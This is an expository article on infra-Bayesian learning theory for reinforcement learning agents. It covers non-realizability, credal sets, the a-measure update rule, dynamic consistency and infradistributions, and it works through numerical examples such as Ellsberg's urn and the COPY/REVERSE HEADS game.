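# Infra-Bayesian learning theory and its guarantees for reinforcement learning agents

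## Learning when the world is not among the agent's hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision for agents that cannot describe their surroundings completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that seeks provable guarantees about how AI systems behave. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in the mathematical wiki nLab classes it as a theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of learning theory in which an agent learns how to act by acting and observing the results. A Bayesian agent in that setting starts with a collection of complete descriptions of the world and a probability for each. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify a few features of the world and leave the rest unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. The theory takes most of its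 vocabulary and all of its motivation from the ordinary Bayesian theory.

### The agent and its environment

On each turn, the agent chooses an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A history is the record of actions and observations so far. An environment μ specifies the probability μ(o | h, a) of each next observation o, given any history h and next action a. A policy π specifies the probability π(a | h) that the agent takes action a after any history h.

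Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates this with a bird that has three levers. Stepping on lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3. These probabilities are the same on every turn, but the definition doesn't require that. For example, a lever might release seeds only if the bird's previous step was on a different one. Suppose the bird's policy begins with a coin flip between levers 1 and 2. The probability that the first turn is "lever 1, no seeds" is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of a longer history is a product of such factors, one pair per turn. So a policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over the agent's possible histories.

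A loss function attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each turn, here 0 for seeds and 1 for none. If the losses are ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the total loss is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

where the discount rate γ, a number below one, makes each later turn count a little less than the one before. Without discounting, an endless life could pile up infinite loss under good and bad policies alike, and there would be nothing to compare. The factor (1 − γ) normalises the sum: the weights add up to one, so the total also lies between 0 and 1.

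If γ = 0.99 were the chance of surviving each turn, the agent would live 1/(1 − γ) = 100 turns on average. This number is its effective lifespan. A bird that gets no seeds for the first ten turns and gets them on every turn after that has a total loss of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. At γ = 0.999, the effective lifespan is 1,000 turns and the loss from the same ten turns is about 0.010. As γ approaches one, the loss from any fixed period of experimentation becomes negligible, provided the experimentation does no lasting harm. This is why so many theorems about learning concern that limit.

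Some of the literature counts rewards where Gelb counts losses, but the two problems are the same. If each turn's reward is one minus its loss, the total reward is one minus the total loss, so the policy with the least expected loss also has the greatest expected reward. The worst case is then the lowest reward instead of the highest loss.

### Regret and the Bayes-optimal policy

Write E(π, μ) for the expected total loss of policy π in environment μ. The regret of π in μ is

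Reg(π, μ) = E(π, μ) − min E(π′, μ), with the minimum over all policies π′.

The benchmark is an agent that knows μ from the start. A best policy always exists here because expected loss varies continuously over a compact set of policies. The bird's best policy is to step on lever 1 forever, which has an expected loss of 0.1. Stepping on lever 3 forever has an expected loss of 0.7, so its regret is 0.6. A bird that tries levers 1, 2 and 3 ten times each and then settles on lever 1 has a regret of about 0.08 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

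The bird does not know μ. A Bayesian agent handles this uncertainty with a hypothesis class, which is a collection of environments, and a prior ζ, which gives each environment μ a probability ζ(μ). Its Bayes-optimal policy minimises the prior-weighted average of E(π, μ), and therefore also the average regret, since the benchmark terms do not depend on π. Suppose there are only two levers, one that gives seeds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and the bird considers each equally likely to be the good one. If the left lever gives seeds on the first try, the probability that it is the good one rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second success raises it to 0.9. The Bayes-optimal policy allows for all such updates in advance, so a step can be worth taking for what the bird will learn from its outcome. The class is learnable if one family of policies can reach vanishing regret under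 every hypothesis in it.

### Why the true environment is missing

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If the prior also gives that environment positive probability, the prior has a "grain of truth". Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that, by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the agent's predictions about what will happen under the policy it follows then converge to the truth. However, its beliefs about what would have happened under some other policy may stay wrong forever.

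Without the grain of truth, the guarantee no longer holds, though how much the predictions suffer varies. Gelb illustrates this with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After n flips with k heads, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a probability of heads of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, this probability converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern, but no coin in the hypothesis class fits better. Suppose instead that the runs double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it keeps favouring that side for roughly the first third of the next run. The prediction never converges, and each spell of error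 is longer than the last.

One reason to expect the true environment to be missing from a real-world agent's hypotheses is that the world is too complex to compute. Kosoy (2017) observes in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a learner always needs more computation than any one of its hypotheses, because it has to compute with them. The physical world contains processes that take far more computation than any particular learner, so the learner's hypotheses cannot include an exact description of the world. In a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." This belief is false, but the agents give it probability one, so no amount of evidence can change it.

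The other reason is that the world contains the agent. An AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world it is trying to learn about, so a hypothesis that described the world perfectly would have to include a perfect model of the agent, including all its hypotheses. Gelb calls the impossibility of such a self-model irreflexivity. The obstacle is logical as well as computational, since an agent that could read a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite. The same problem arises with other agents of equal or greater complexity. If one agent models a second perfectly, the second cannot model the first perfectly, because it would then have a perfect model of itself.

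A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can learn a hypothesis without being able to run it. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no two joined). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart with one query. For a graph of n points with every pair joined, the largest clique has size n and the largest independent set has size 1. A reply in the same thread conceded the example but called it contrived. Escaping non-realizability in practice would require a hypothesis class that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. It is hard to see where such a class would come from, though this is a judgement of plausibility rather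 than a theorem.

Gelb also gives an example in which the second reason makes an agent lose money. Omega, a very good predictor, knows the answers to two yes-no questions and knows how its opponent Bob would answer each. To Bob, each question is a coin toss. Omega picks one question and offers Bob a bet on it. Bob gains $1.10 if he answers correctly, loses $1 if he answers incorrectly, and may decline. He is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his reply does not affect the facts. Whichever question Omega picks, Bob's distribution must give one of the two answers a probability of at least one half, so the bet looks worth at least five cents. But Bob's answers to both questions are correct only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick a question that he gets wrong. His true expectation is 1.10 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4, a loss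 of 47.5 cents a round. An agent that considered the whole set of such joint distributions, and judged each bet by the least favourable of them, would decline and lose nothing.

Learning theory has results for the non-realizable, or agnostic, case, where the usual aim is to do as well as the best approximation within the hypothesis class. This works well for prediction from independent samples, but Appel and Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) reports few analogues for reinforcement learning. Even for a Bayesian who only observes and does not act, the best theorem they found, by Shalizi, requires the true environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stationary distribution in the long run. Kosoy complained on AXRP that physical systems do this when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, and that the interesting things all happen before then.

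### Every second bit

Ideally, an agent would learn the predictable part of its world even when it can't model the rest. For example, if every second bit in a sequence is 0 and the rest follow no rule that the agent can compute, a person would quickly notice the zeros and rely on them without any theory of the other bits.

A Bayesian learner has no direct way to hold that belief. Each of its hypotheses must assign a probability to every bit, including those the learner knows nothing about, so the free bits affect which hypothesis it comes to favour. Suppose nine in ten of the free bits are in fact 1, in some uncomputable arrangement, and the learner has two hypotheses. Under the first, every second bit is certainly 0 and the free bits are fair coin flips. Under the second, every second bit is 0 with probability only 0.8, and each free bit is 1 with probability 0.9. The first hypothesis is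 exactly right about the regularity, but the second fits the free bits better and gains on the first by a factor of about 1.16 with each pair of bits. After a hundred pairs, the evidence favours the second by about two million to one, and the learner gives the next regular bit a probability of about 0.8 of being 0, even though all hundred so far have been 0.

Adding a third hypothesis that combines the good halves would fix this case, but the free bits may have further structure that another faulty hypothesis happens to match. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses, learns an exact rule of this kind but needs unlimited computing power.

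The infra-Bayesian remedy is to use a set of probability distributions as the hypothesis. Here the set contains every distribution over sequences in which every second bit is 0 with probability one. These distributions disagree about the free bits in every possible way. Averaging them would not work, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, because the average is a single distribution with definite predictions about the free bits. Mathematicians call a closed, convex set of distributions like this one a credal set. The agent has a prior over many such sets, and if the true distribution lies in one of them, the agent should learn to exploit that fact.

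An agent that acts can use this fact to guarantee a limit on its loss. Suppose it can either guess each bit, with a loss of 1 if wrong and 0 if right, or pass, with a loss of 0.4. Once it relies on the rule, it can guess 0 on every second turn and pass on the others. If the first bit is free, its total loss is 0.4/(1 + γ), about 0.20 at γ = 0.99, whatever the free bits turn out to be. Passing on every turn would give a total loss of 0.4, and guessing 0 on every turn could give one as high as 0.50.

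### Origins of the theory

Kosoy first pursued the idea for forecasting without actions. Her 2017 paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2018), defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Its main theorem is that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model in the collection that the true distribution satisfies. The paper's own example is a sequence in which each bit at an odd position copies the bit before it. Another example is a three-valued signal in which each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

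The proof uses an imaginary betting market. Each incomplete model gets a set of gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true. The forecast is the market's price, set so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so no single gambler can profit without limit. If the model is true and the forecast kept straying from it, the model's gamblers would profit without limit, so the forecast has to converge. This convergence is weaker than the kind Blackwell and Dubins obtain in the realizable case, and Kosoy's earlier forum post *learning incomplete models using dominant markets* left open whether the stronger kind is possible.

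Kosoy set out the wider agenda in 2018, according to her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In August 2020, a sequence of posts she wrote with Appel, who used the name Diffractor, extended the work from forecasting to action. Appel had meant to condense Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one short piece, but the details did not work out. Kosoy then found a more general mathematical object that had the earlier ideas as special cases, and five months later the result superseded those posts. By Appel and Kosoy's account, almost all the ideas and theorems were hers, while he fleshed out the proofs and wrote everything up. A later note at the head of the sequence says that its notation is obsolete and refers newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part exposition from 2025 that includes both of Gelb's posts above.

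The central idea predates infra-Bayesianism. Imprecise probability is the study of beliefs that take the form of sets or intervals of probabilities. The field has a learned society and biennial symposia, the first of which was held in Ghent in 1999 (SIPTA, 2017), and economists use it too. Kosoy told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of the field when she had the idea. She claimed that the connection to reinforcement learning and certain generalisations of the sets were new.

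## Sets of probabilities and how to update them

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which has known odds, from what he called unmeasurable uncertainty. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is now called Knightian uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 100 balls, some red and the rest black, and the observer has no idea how many are red.

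A Bayesian observer has to express this ignorance as a single probability. If he considers every count from 0 to 100 equally likely, his probability of drawing red is 0.5, the same as for an urn he has seen filled with 50 balls of each colour. He bets by this figure even if he has little confidence in it. An observer with Knightian uncertainty instead believes the whole set of distributions over the two colours, one for each probability of red between 0 and 1. If she then learns that at most 25 balls are red, she discards every distribution that gives red a probability above 0.25 and remains just as ignorant about the rest. The Bayesian, with equal weight on each count from 0 to 25, would now give red a probability of 0.125.

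Both of her sets are closed and convex, as credal sets must be. A convex set contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. If her set for the urn includes probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11 for red, it must also include 0.105, even though no whole number of red balls gives that probability. Someone may have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put in 10 red balls or 11. An observer who can't rule out either count, and has no view on which is likelier, can't rule out the coin toss either. By the same reasoning, if she knew only that the urn held at most 25 red balls or at least 75, her credal set would still include a probability of 0.5. A closed set contains its limit points. The distributions that give red a probability strictly below 0.25 do not form a closed set, because their probabilities come arbitrarily close to 0.25 without reaching it.

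Neither condition affects what the agent does, as long as it judges each option by its worst case. The update rule is easiest to state for rewards, so the worst case here is the lowest expected reward. Let f be a payoff function, which attaches a reward between 0 and 1 to each outcome. The worst-case expectation of f over a credal set C is

W(f) = min E_μ(f), with the minimum over all distributions μ in C.

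The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected rewards, so adding mixtures to a set never lowers the minimum. Adding the limit points only ensures that some distribution attains it.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if the ball is black and 0 if it is red. When at most 25 balls are red, the expected reward is lowest at 25, so W = 0.75 and the agent prefers the bet to a sure reward of 0.6. Before the agent learned about the limit, every ball might have been red, so W was 0 and it preferred the sure reward. W is the lowest expected reward over distributions, not the lowest reward over outcomes. An agent that looked only at the worst outcome would always choose the sure reward, because the bet can pay 0 in both cases.

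Worst-case expectations also behave differently from ordinary ones when an agent combines bets. Under a single distribution, the expected value of a half-and-half combination is always the average of the two bets' expected values. Under total ignorance, a bet on black and a bet on red each have a worst-case expectation of 0, but an agent that puts half its stake on each colour gets 0.5 for certain.

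### Updating each distribution separately

Suppose the observer draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again. She has a set of distributions where a Bayesian would have one, so the obvious way to learn from the draws is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution and keep the set of results. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) argues that this method throws away information and makes the agent depart from its own best plan.

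The urn shows how much information this update can lose. Suppose that at most 25 balls are red and that the first hundred draws are all black. This result is certain if the urn has no red balls, but has a chance of about one in three trillion if it has 25. The update still keeps the distributions for both urns, which give red a probability of 0 and 0.25 respectively on the next draw, as before. The observer's range for that draw is therefore still 0 to 0.25, and she has learned nothing. A plan made before the first draw could have taken the observed frequencies into account, and would have done well in the long run whatever the true proportion of red balls.

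Appel and Kosoy illustrate the problem with two distributions, A and B. A gives some observation a probability of 0.5, and B gives it 0.01. After the observation, updating each distribution separately leaves both in the set and treats them equally, although A gave the observation fifty times the probability that B did. Bayes' rule first deletes the outcomes that did not occur and then renormalises, scaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The natural remedy is to skip the second step, so that A keeps a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 0.01.

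Weights alone make matters worse. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions. Action x earns 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and action y earns 0.1 under A and 0.9 under B. With separate updating they tie, each with a worst case of 0.1. With the weights, x is worth 0.45 under A and 0.001 under B, while y is worth 0.05 under A and 0.009 under B. B is now the worst case for both actions because everything under B has been multiplied by a tiny number. The agent therefore picks y, the better action under B, even though B gave the observation a very low probability.

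This calculation ignores the case where the observation does not come, which has probability 0.99 under B and 0.5 under A. If the agent would have earned, say, 0.6 in that case, it contributes 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under B and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under A. With these amounts included, x is worth 0.75 under A and 0.595 under B, while y is worth 0.35 under A and 0.603 under B. The worst case is 0.595 for x and 0.35 for y, so x is clearly better.

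### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

An example from the 2020 introduction shows that the missing branch matters even when the weights are equal. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, whatever it says. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

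There are four deterministic policies, and the table gives the expected reward of each.

| On heads, say | On tails, say | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows, which guarantees 0.5.

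Suppose the coin comes up heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so updating them separately discards no difference in likelihood. After the update, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though it had earlier calculated that one guarantees twice as much as the other.

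To recover that calculation, the agent has to include what it would have earned on tails. If its policy is to say "tails" in the tails branch, that branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now adds 0.5 in COPY and nothing in REVERSE HEADS, for totals of 1 and 0.25. Saying "tails" adds nothing in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, for totals of 0.5 and 0.75. The guarantee is the lower total, which is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails".

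The answer depends on the agent's policy for the branch that did not happen. An agent that would foolishly have said "heads" on tails gets 0 from the tails branch in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On heads, saying "heads" brings its totals to 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" brings them to 0 and 0.75. The guarantees are 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so this agent should say "heads". The coin, the environments and the observation are the same as before, but the tails branch now contributes nothing in COPY, so the agent can only guarantee more than 0 by saying "heads".

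An agent that could randomise would do better than any policy in the table. If it always says "tails" on tails, and says "heads" on heads one time in four, it earns 0.625 in both environments. Appel and Kosoy exclude such policies because they require a source of randomness that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment, and using it as one of the agent's actions. This allows for a generator that is biased or insecure, or for an agent that has none, such as a nanobot too small to carry a good one.

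In this example the agent is indifferent, so a tie-breaking rule could make it follow the plan. The tie disappears if REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" on heads. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while naming the side that the coin shows guarantees only 0.3. After separate updating, however, "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent says "heads" and loses the guarantee of 0.5.

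Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if reaching a point it had planned for never by itself gives it a reason to abandon its plan. More exactly, if two policies differ only after some history, and the agent prefers one of them once that history has occurred, it must also have preferred that policy at the start.

The reader who proposed the change to REVERSE HEADS drew the opposite conclusion, asking why an agent that has seen heads should defer to an earlier self that had not. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. Her stronger argument was that a regret bound measures a policy from the standpoint of the prior, so a learning algorithm meant to satisfy one has to stay consistent with that standpoint. She allowed an exception for agents with reason to trust their later reasoning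 more than their earlier reasoning, for example because they have since run computations that they could not run before.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle adamShimi uses to explain the idea, shows how inconsistency can leave an agent worse off. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to the city only if he expects the traveller to pay on arrival. In Appel's numerical version, the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, and the traveller's reward is 0 for dying in the desert, 0.4 for arriving and paying, and 0.5 for arriving and keeping the money. A policy of paying has an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of not paying has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But a traveller who reconsiders in the city, and looks only at the rewards he can still get, would refuse to pay because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The driver would almost certainly foresee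 this and leave him in the desert. The probabilities here depend on the policy itself, and infra-Bayesian hypotheses, called laws, can express this dependence.

### The update rule

Both failures have the same repair. For each distribution in the set, the agent keeps two extra pieces of information, namely how much weight the distribution has after the observations so far, and how much expected reward it has already secured on the branches that did not happen. Appel and Kosoy call the combination an a-measure. It is a pair (m, b), where m attaches a non-negative weight to each outcome and b is a non-negative number. The weights need not add up to one, so m can also be written λμ, a probability distribution μ multiplied by its total weight λ. The value of a payoff function f under the pair is

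m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum, over all outcomes, of the weight times the payoff. The "a" stands for "affine", the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant. An ordinary distribution μ is the a-measure (μ, 0), and the worst-case expectation W(f) over a set of a-measures is the lowest value of m(f) + b in the set.

Suppose the agent observes an event Z. Let g be the payoff function that describes what its policy earns outside Z, and write [f; g] for the payoff function that equals f on Z and g everywhere else. The update replaces each a-measure in the set as follows:

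(m, b) → (m_Z, b + m[0; g] − W[0; g]) / S, where S = W[1; g] − W[0; g].

Here m_Z is m with all the weight outside Z deleted, which is the first half of Bayes' rule. The term m[0; g] is the expected reward that m gives outside Z. Adding it to b keeps that reward in the total after the outcomes outside Z are deleted. These two changes are specific to each a-measure, and together they make all the adjustments the examples required.

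The remaining terms normalise the set and are the same for every a-measure in it. W[0; g] is the worst-case expectation of an agent that earns nothing on Z. The agent is guaranteed this much whatever it does next, so the rule subtracts it, and the lowest b in the new set becomes 0. S is how much the worst-case expectation rises if the agent earns the full reward everywhere on Z instead of nothing. Dividing every a-measure by S gives the constant payoff 1 a worst-case expectation of 1 again and keeps the a-measures' relative weights.

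In the coin game, an outcome consists of an environment and a side of the coin, and each possible answer on heads defines a payoff function on the outcomes in which the coin shows heads. For the agent that says "tails" on tails, W[0; g] is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.25. If it could earn 1 on heads in both environments, its totals would be 1 and 0.75, so W[1; g] = 0.75 and S = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. COPY starts with a weight of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 secured on tails, and the update turns this into a weight of 1 and a b of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. REVERSE HEADS gets a weight of 1 and a b of 0. Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as planned.

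For the agent that says "heads" on tails, S is again 0.5 but W[0; g] is 0. COPY then has a b of 0 and REVERSE HEADS has a b of 0.5, so the worst-case values are 0.5 for "heads" and 0 for "tails".

S plays the role that the probability of the observation plays in Bayes' rule, and in these two cases it equals the probability of heads. In general, S is better understood as the amount at stake on Z. With a credal set and g equal to 0 everywhere, S is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to Z. With g equal to 1 everywhere, it is the highest. For the urn with at most 25 red balls, S for drawing black is 0.75 when g is 0 and 1 when g is 1. In the example with A and B, where g was 0.6, S is 0.304, which is not the probability that either distribution gives to the observation. If S is 0, nothing the agent does on Z can improve its worst case, and the update rule is undefined,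 just as Bayes' rule is for an observation of probability zero.

When the set contains a single ordinary distribution μ, m[0; g] and W[0; g] are equal and cancel, and S is the probability of Z, so the update is exactly Bayes' rule. The term g never appears in Bayesian textbooks because, under one distribution, the reward outside Z adds the same constant to every option on Z and can't change which option is best. With several distributions, it adds a different constant to the expected reward under each, so it can change which distribution is the worst case.

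Dynamic consistency now takes one line to prove. Write W′ for the worst-case expectation after the update. Rearranging the definition gives

W[f; g] = W[0; g] + S · W′(f).

The left side is the initial value of a policy that earns f on Z and g elsewhere. On the right, W[0; g] and S do not depend on f, and S is positive whenever the update is possible. Updating therefore doesn't change the ranking of two policies that differ only on Z. If g stays the same, updating on one event and then on another gives the same result as a single update on both, so the order of observations doesn't matter either.

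The rule extends to a prior over several sets, which infra-Bayesian agents use to learn. If the prior gives the i-th set a probability ζ_i, the value of a payoff function f is the prior-weighted average of the worst-case expectations W_i(f). After an observation, the agent updates each set by the rule above and gives it a new probability proportional to ζ_i · S_i, where S_i is the amount at stake under that set. Bayes' theorem has the same form, with the likelihood in place of S_i.

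For example, suppose the observer of the urn gives equal probability to "at most 25 balls are red" and to "any number of balls may be red", and earns nothing unless she draws black. If she does draw black, S is 0.75 for the first set and 0 for the second, so all the probability moves to the first. The second set is consistent with the draw, but its worst case is an urn with no black balls, where nothing she does on drawing black can help. Since her choices make no difference under the second set, it has no influence on her decision, and the update removes it.

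A drawback of the rule is that the agent must know g, which means knowing what it would have done on every branch it did not see and what this would have earned. adamShimi points out that the rule gives no way to compute this. Because the update uses g, an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs also depend on its goals and plans. Two Bayesians with the same prior and the same evidence always have the same posterior, but the two agents in the coin game started with the same set, saw the same side of the coin, and finished with different a-measures because they would have acted differently on tails.

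### Infradistributions

After the update on heads, the worst-case expectation of the agent that says "tails" on tails is

W′(f) = min( f(COPY) + 0.5, f(REVERSE HEADS) ).

No credal set has W′ as its worst-case expectation. Halving every reward must also halve the worst-case expectation over a credal set. But saying "tails" on heads pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, which gives W′ = 0.5, and halving those rewards to 0 and 0.5 leaves W′ at 0.5. So an agent that starts with a credal set may no longer have one after a single observation. A theory of updating needs a larger class of beliefs, in which updating any member gives another member. Infradistributions are that class, and credal sets are the special case that infra-Bayesian texts call crisp.

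There are two equivalent definitions. In the first, an infradistribution is a non-empty set of a-measures that is closed and convex, for the same reasons as a credal set. It is also normalised, which means that W(0) = 0 and W(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the payoff functions that are constant at those values. Finally, it is complete in the sense that it already contains every a-measure that one could add without lowering W(f) for any payoff function f. (There is also a technical condition, that W be uniformly continuous, which matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes.)

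The completeness condition requires a set to include certain a-measures that never change its worst case. For example, if an a-measure in the set gives some outcome a weight of at least 0.3, the set must also include the a-measure made by removing 0.3 of that weight and adding 0.3 to b. Since no payoff exceeds 1, this change can't lower the a-measure's value. Once completed, two sets that agree on the worst-case expectation of every payoff function become the same set, so two different infradistributions must value at least one payoff function differently.

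The step, −0.3 on one outcome and +0.3 on b, is not an a-measure because it has a negative weight. Appel and Kosoy therefore do much of the mathematics with sa-measures ("s" for "signed"), which allow negative weights as long as b is at least as large as their combined size. They compare these to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear during a calculation but not in its result.

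The second definition leaves out the distributions altogether. An infradistribution is a function W that assigns a number to every continuous payoff function and has these properties:

- It is monotone: if f pays at least as much as f′ on every outcome, then W(f) ≥ W(f′).
- It is concave: W(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ pW(f) + (1 − p)W(f′) for every p between 0 and 1.
- It is normalised: W(0) = 0 and W(1) = 1.

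The same continuity condition applies. The bets on the urn are an example of concavity. Under total ignorance, a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth 0, but half of each is worth 0.5. Concavity holds for every set of a-measures, because the a-measure that is worst for a combination of two bets need not be the worst for either bet alone.

W(f) is the lowest value of m(f) + b over the pairs (m, b) in the set. The theorem is that one can also recover the set from W. Given any W with the properties above, the set consists of all pairs (m, b), including signed ones, for which m(f) + b is at least W(f) for every payoff function f. This set is the only infradistribution whose worst-case expectation is W. The result is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis. In the simplest case, one can reconstruct a concave curve in the plane from the straight lines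 that touch it or pass above it. Each pair (m, b) corresponds to one such line.

In practice, the duality lets a mathematician define an operation on whichever side makes it simple. On the side of functions, the update rule shrinks to

W′(f) = (W[f; g] − W[0; g]) / S.

When infradistributions are represented as functions, a prior over them is a weighted average of those functions. In the set representation, it consists of every a-measure formed by choosing one from each set and averaging them with the prior's weights. Appel needed a long argument to show that the resulting set is closed. The update formula also covers evidence that is more likely under some outcomes than others but does not settle which occurred. If L(x) is the probability of the evidence given outcome x, Lf + (1 − L)g replaces [f; g] and the rest of the formula stays the same.

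The duality also shows how infradistributions differ from ordinary probability distributions. An expectation under a single distribution is monotone and normalised too, but it is linear, so the value of a combination of bets equals the combination of their values. Replacing linearity with concavity is the only change, so much of probability theory has a counterpart here, including products, conditional distributions and a version of Bayes' theorem. Kosoy has suggested that the duality makes worst-case reasoning look less peculiar as well, since a concave expectation is a fairly general way to represent risk aversion and mathematical economists already use it for that purpose.

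### Earlier versions of the rule

In 2020, Appel and Kosoy listed the extra data in a-measures, and the consistent update it makes possible, among their main innovations. Kosoy has since credited the rule to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. By Kosoy's account, they published an equivalent rule in 1993, although they describe beliefs as rankings of possible actions and use neither a-measures nor concave functions. adamShimi also points to earlier books by Peter Walley, on sets of distributions, and Shige Peng, on nonlinear expectations. The main novelty that Kosoy claims is the link with reinforcement learning and its consequences for decision theory.

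She also doubts that learning depends on the update rule. When another researcher wrote that a good rule had been necessary for guarantees in worlds too complex to compute, Kosoy answered that she was not sure this was true, and that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. One reason to think she is right is that a regret bound applies to a policy, which already specifies what the agent does after every possible history. An agent that could compute its best policy at the outset would therefore never need to update. The rule matters for an agent that works out its decisions as observations come in, as programs written in 2026 do.

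Kosoy was also unsure which infradistributions the theory needs. Her first results on learning algorithms suggested a class even narrower than credal sets, while some of her other work seemed to fit a different class better. Credal sets are enough for the basic definitions of learning.

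## Hypotheses that constrain the environment without fixing it

### Laws and the environments behind them

A single set of distributions was enough to describe the urn because the observer could not influence the draw. An agent's policy does influence what it observes, so an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a function Λ that assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of probability distributions over infinite histories. Researchers now call such a function a law, but the 2020 posts called it a belief function. An ordinary environment is a law in which every Λ(π) contains only the distribution that π and the environment produce together.

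The agent judges a policy by its worst-case expected loss,

E(π, Λ) = max E_μ(L), with the maximum over all distributions μ in Λ(π),

and chooses a policy for which this number is as low as possible.

The most direct way to construct a law is from a set of environments. Write μ^π for the distribution over histories that policy π produces in environment μ. The law that a set 𝓔 of environments generates is

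Λ(π) = the closed convex hull of { μ^π : μ in 𝓔 },

which is the smallest credal set containing all these distributions. Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (2025) calls this a crisp causal law. It is crisp because its values are credal sets, and causal because each environment responds only to the actions that the agent has actually taken. Since mixtures and limit points don't affect the worst case, the agent is in effect preparing for the worst environment in 𝓔.

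Two sets of environments can generate the same law even if they have no environment in common. Suppose an agent guesses "heads" or "tails" and then sees a coin. One set contains an environment where the coin always shows heads and another where it always shows tails. The second set contains an environment where the coin always matches the guess and another where it never does. Whichever guess the agent makes, each set has one environment in which it then sees heads and one in which it sees tails. The two sets therefore produce the same distributions for each policy, so they generate the same law. Appel and Kosoy used an example of this kind to explain why they treat the law as the hypothesis and the set of environments as one way of writing it down. Adding an environment to a set may change nothing that the agent could detect. Each causal law has a largest set of environments that generates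 it, consisting of every environment μ for which μ^π lies in Λ(π) for all π. In the coin example, that set includes all four environments.

The example relies on the agent's policy being deterministic. Suppose the agent loses 1 for a wrong guess. If it could guess by tossing a coin that nothing else can read, its expected loss would be 0.5 in both environments of the first set. In the second set, it would still lose 1 with the coin that disagrees. A law does not capture this difference, which is reasonable for an agent that can't count on having a private coin.

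### Bandits and processes with states

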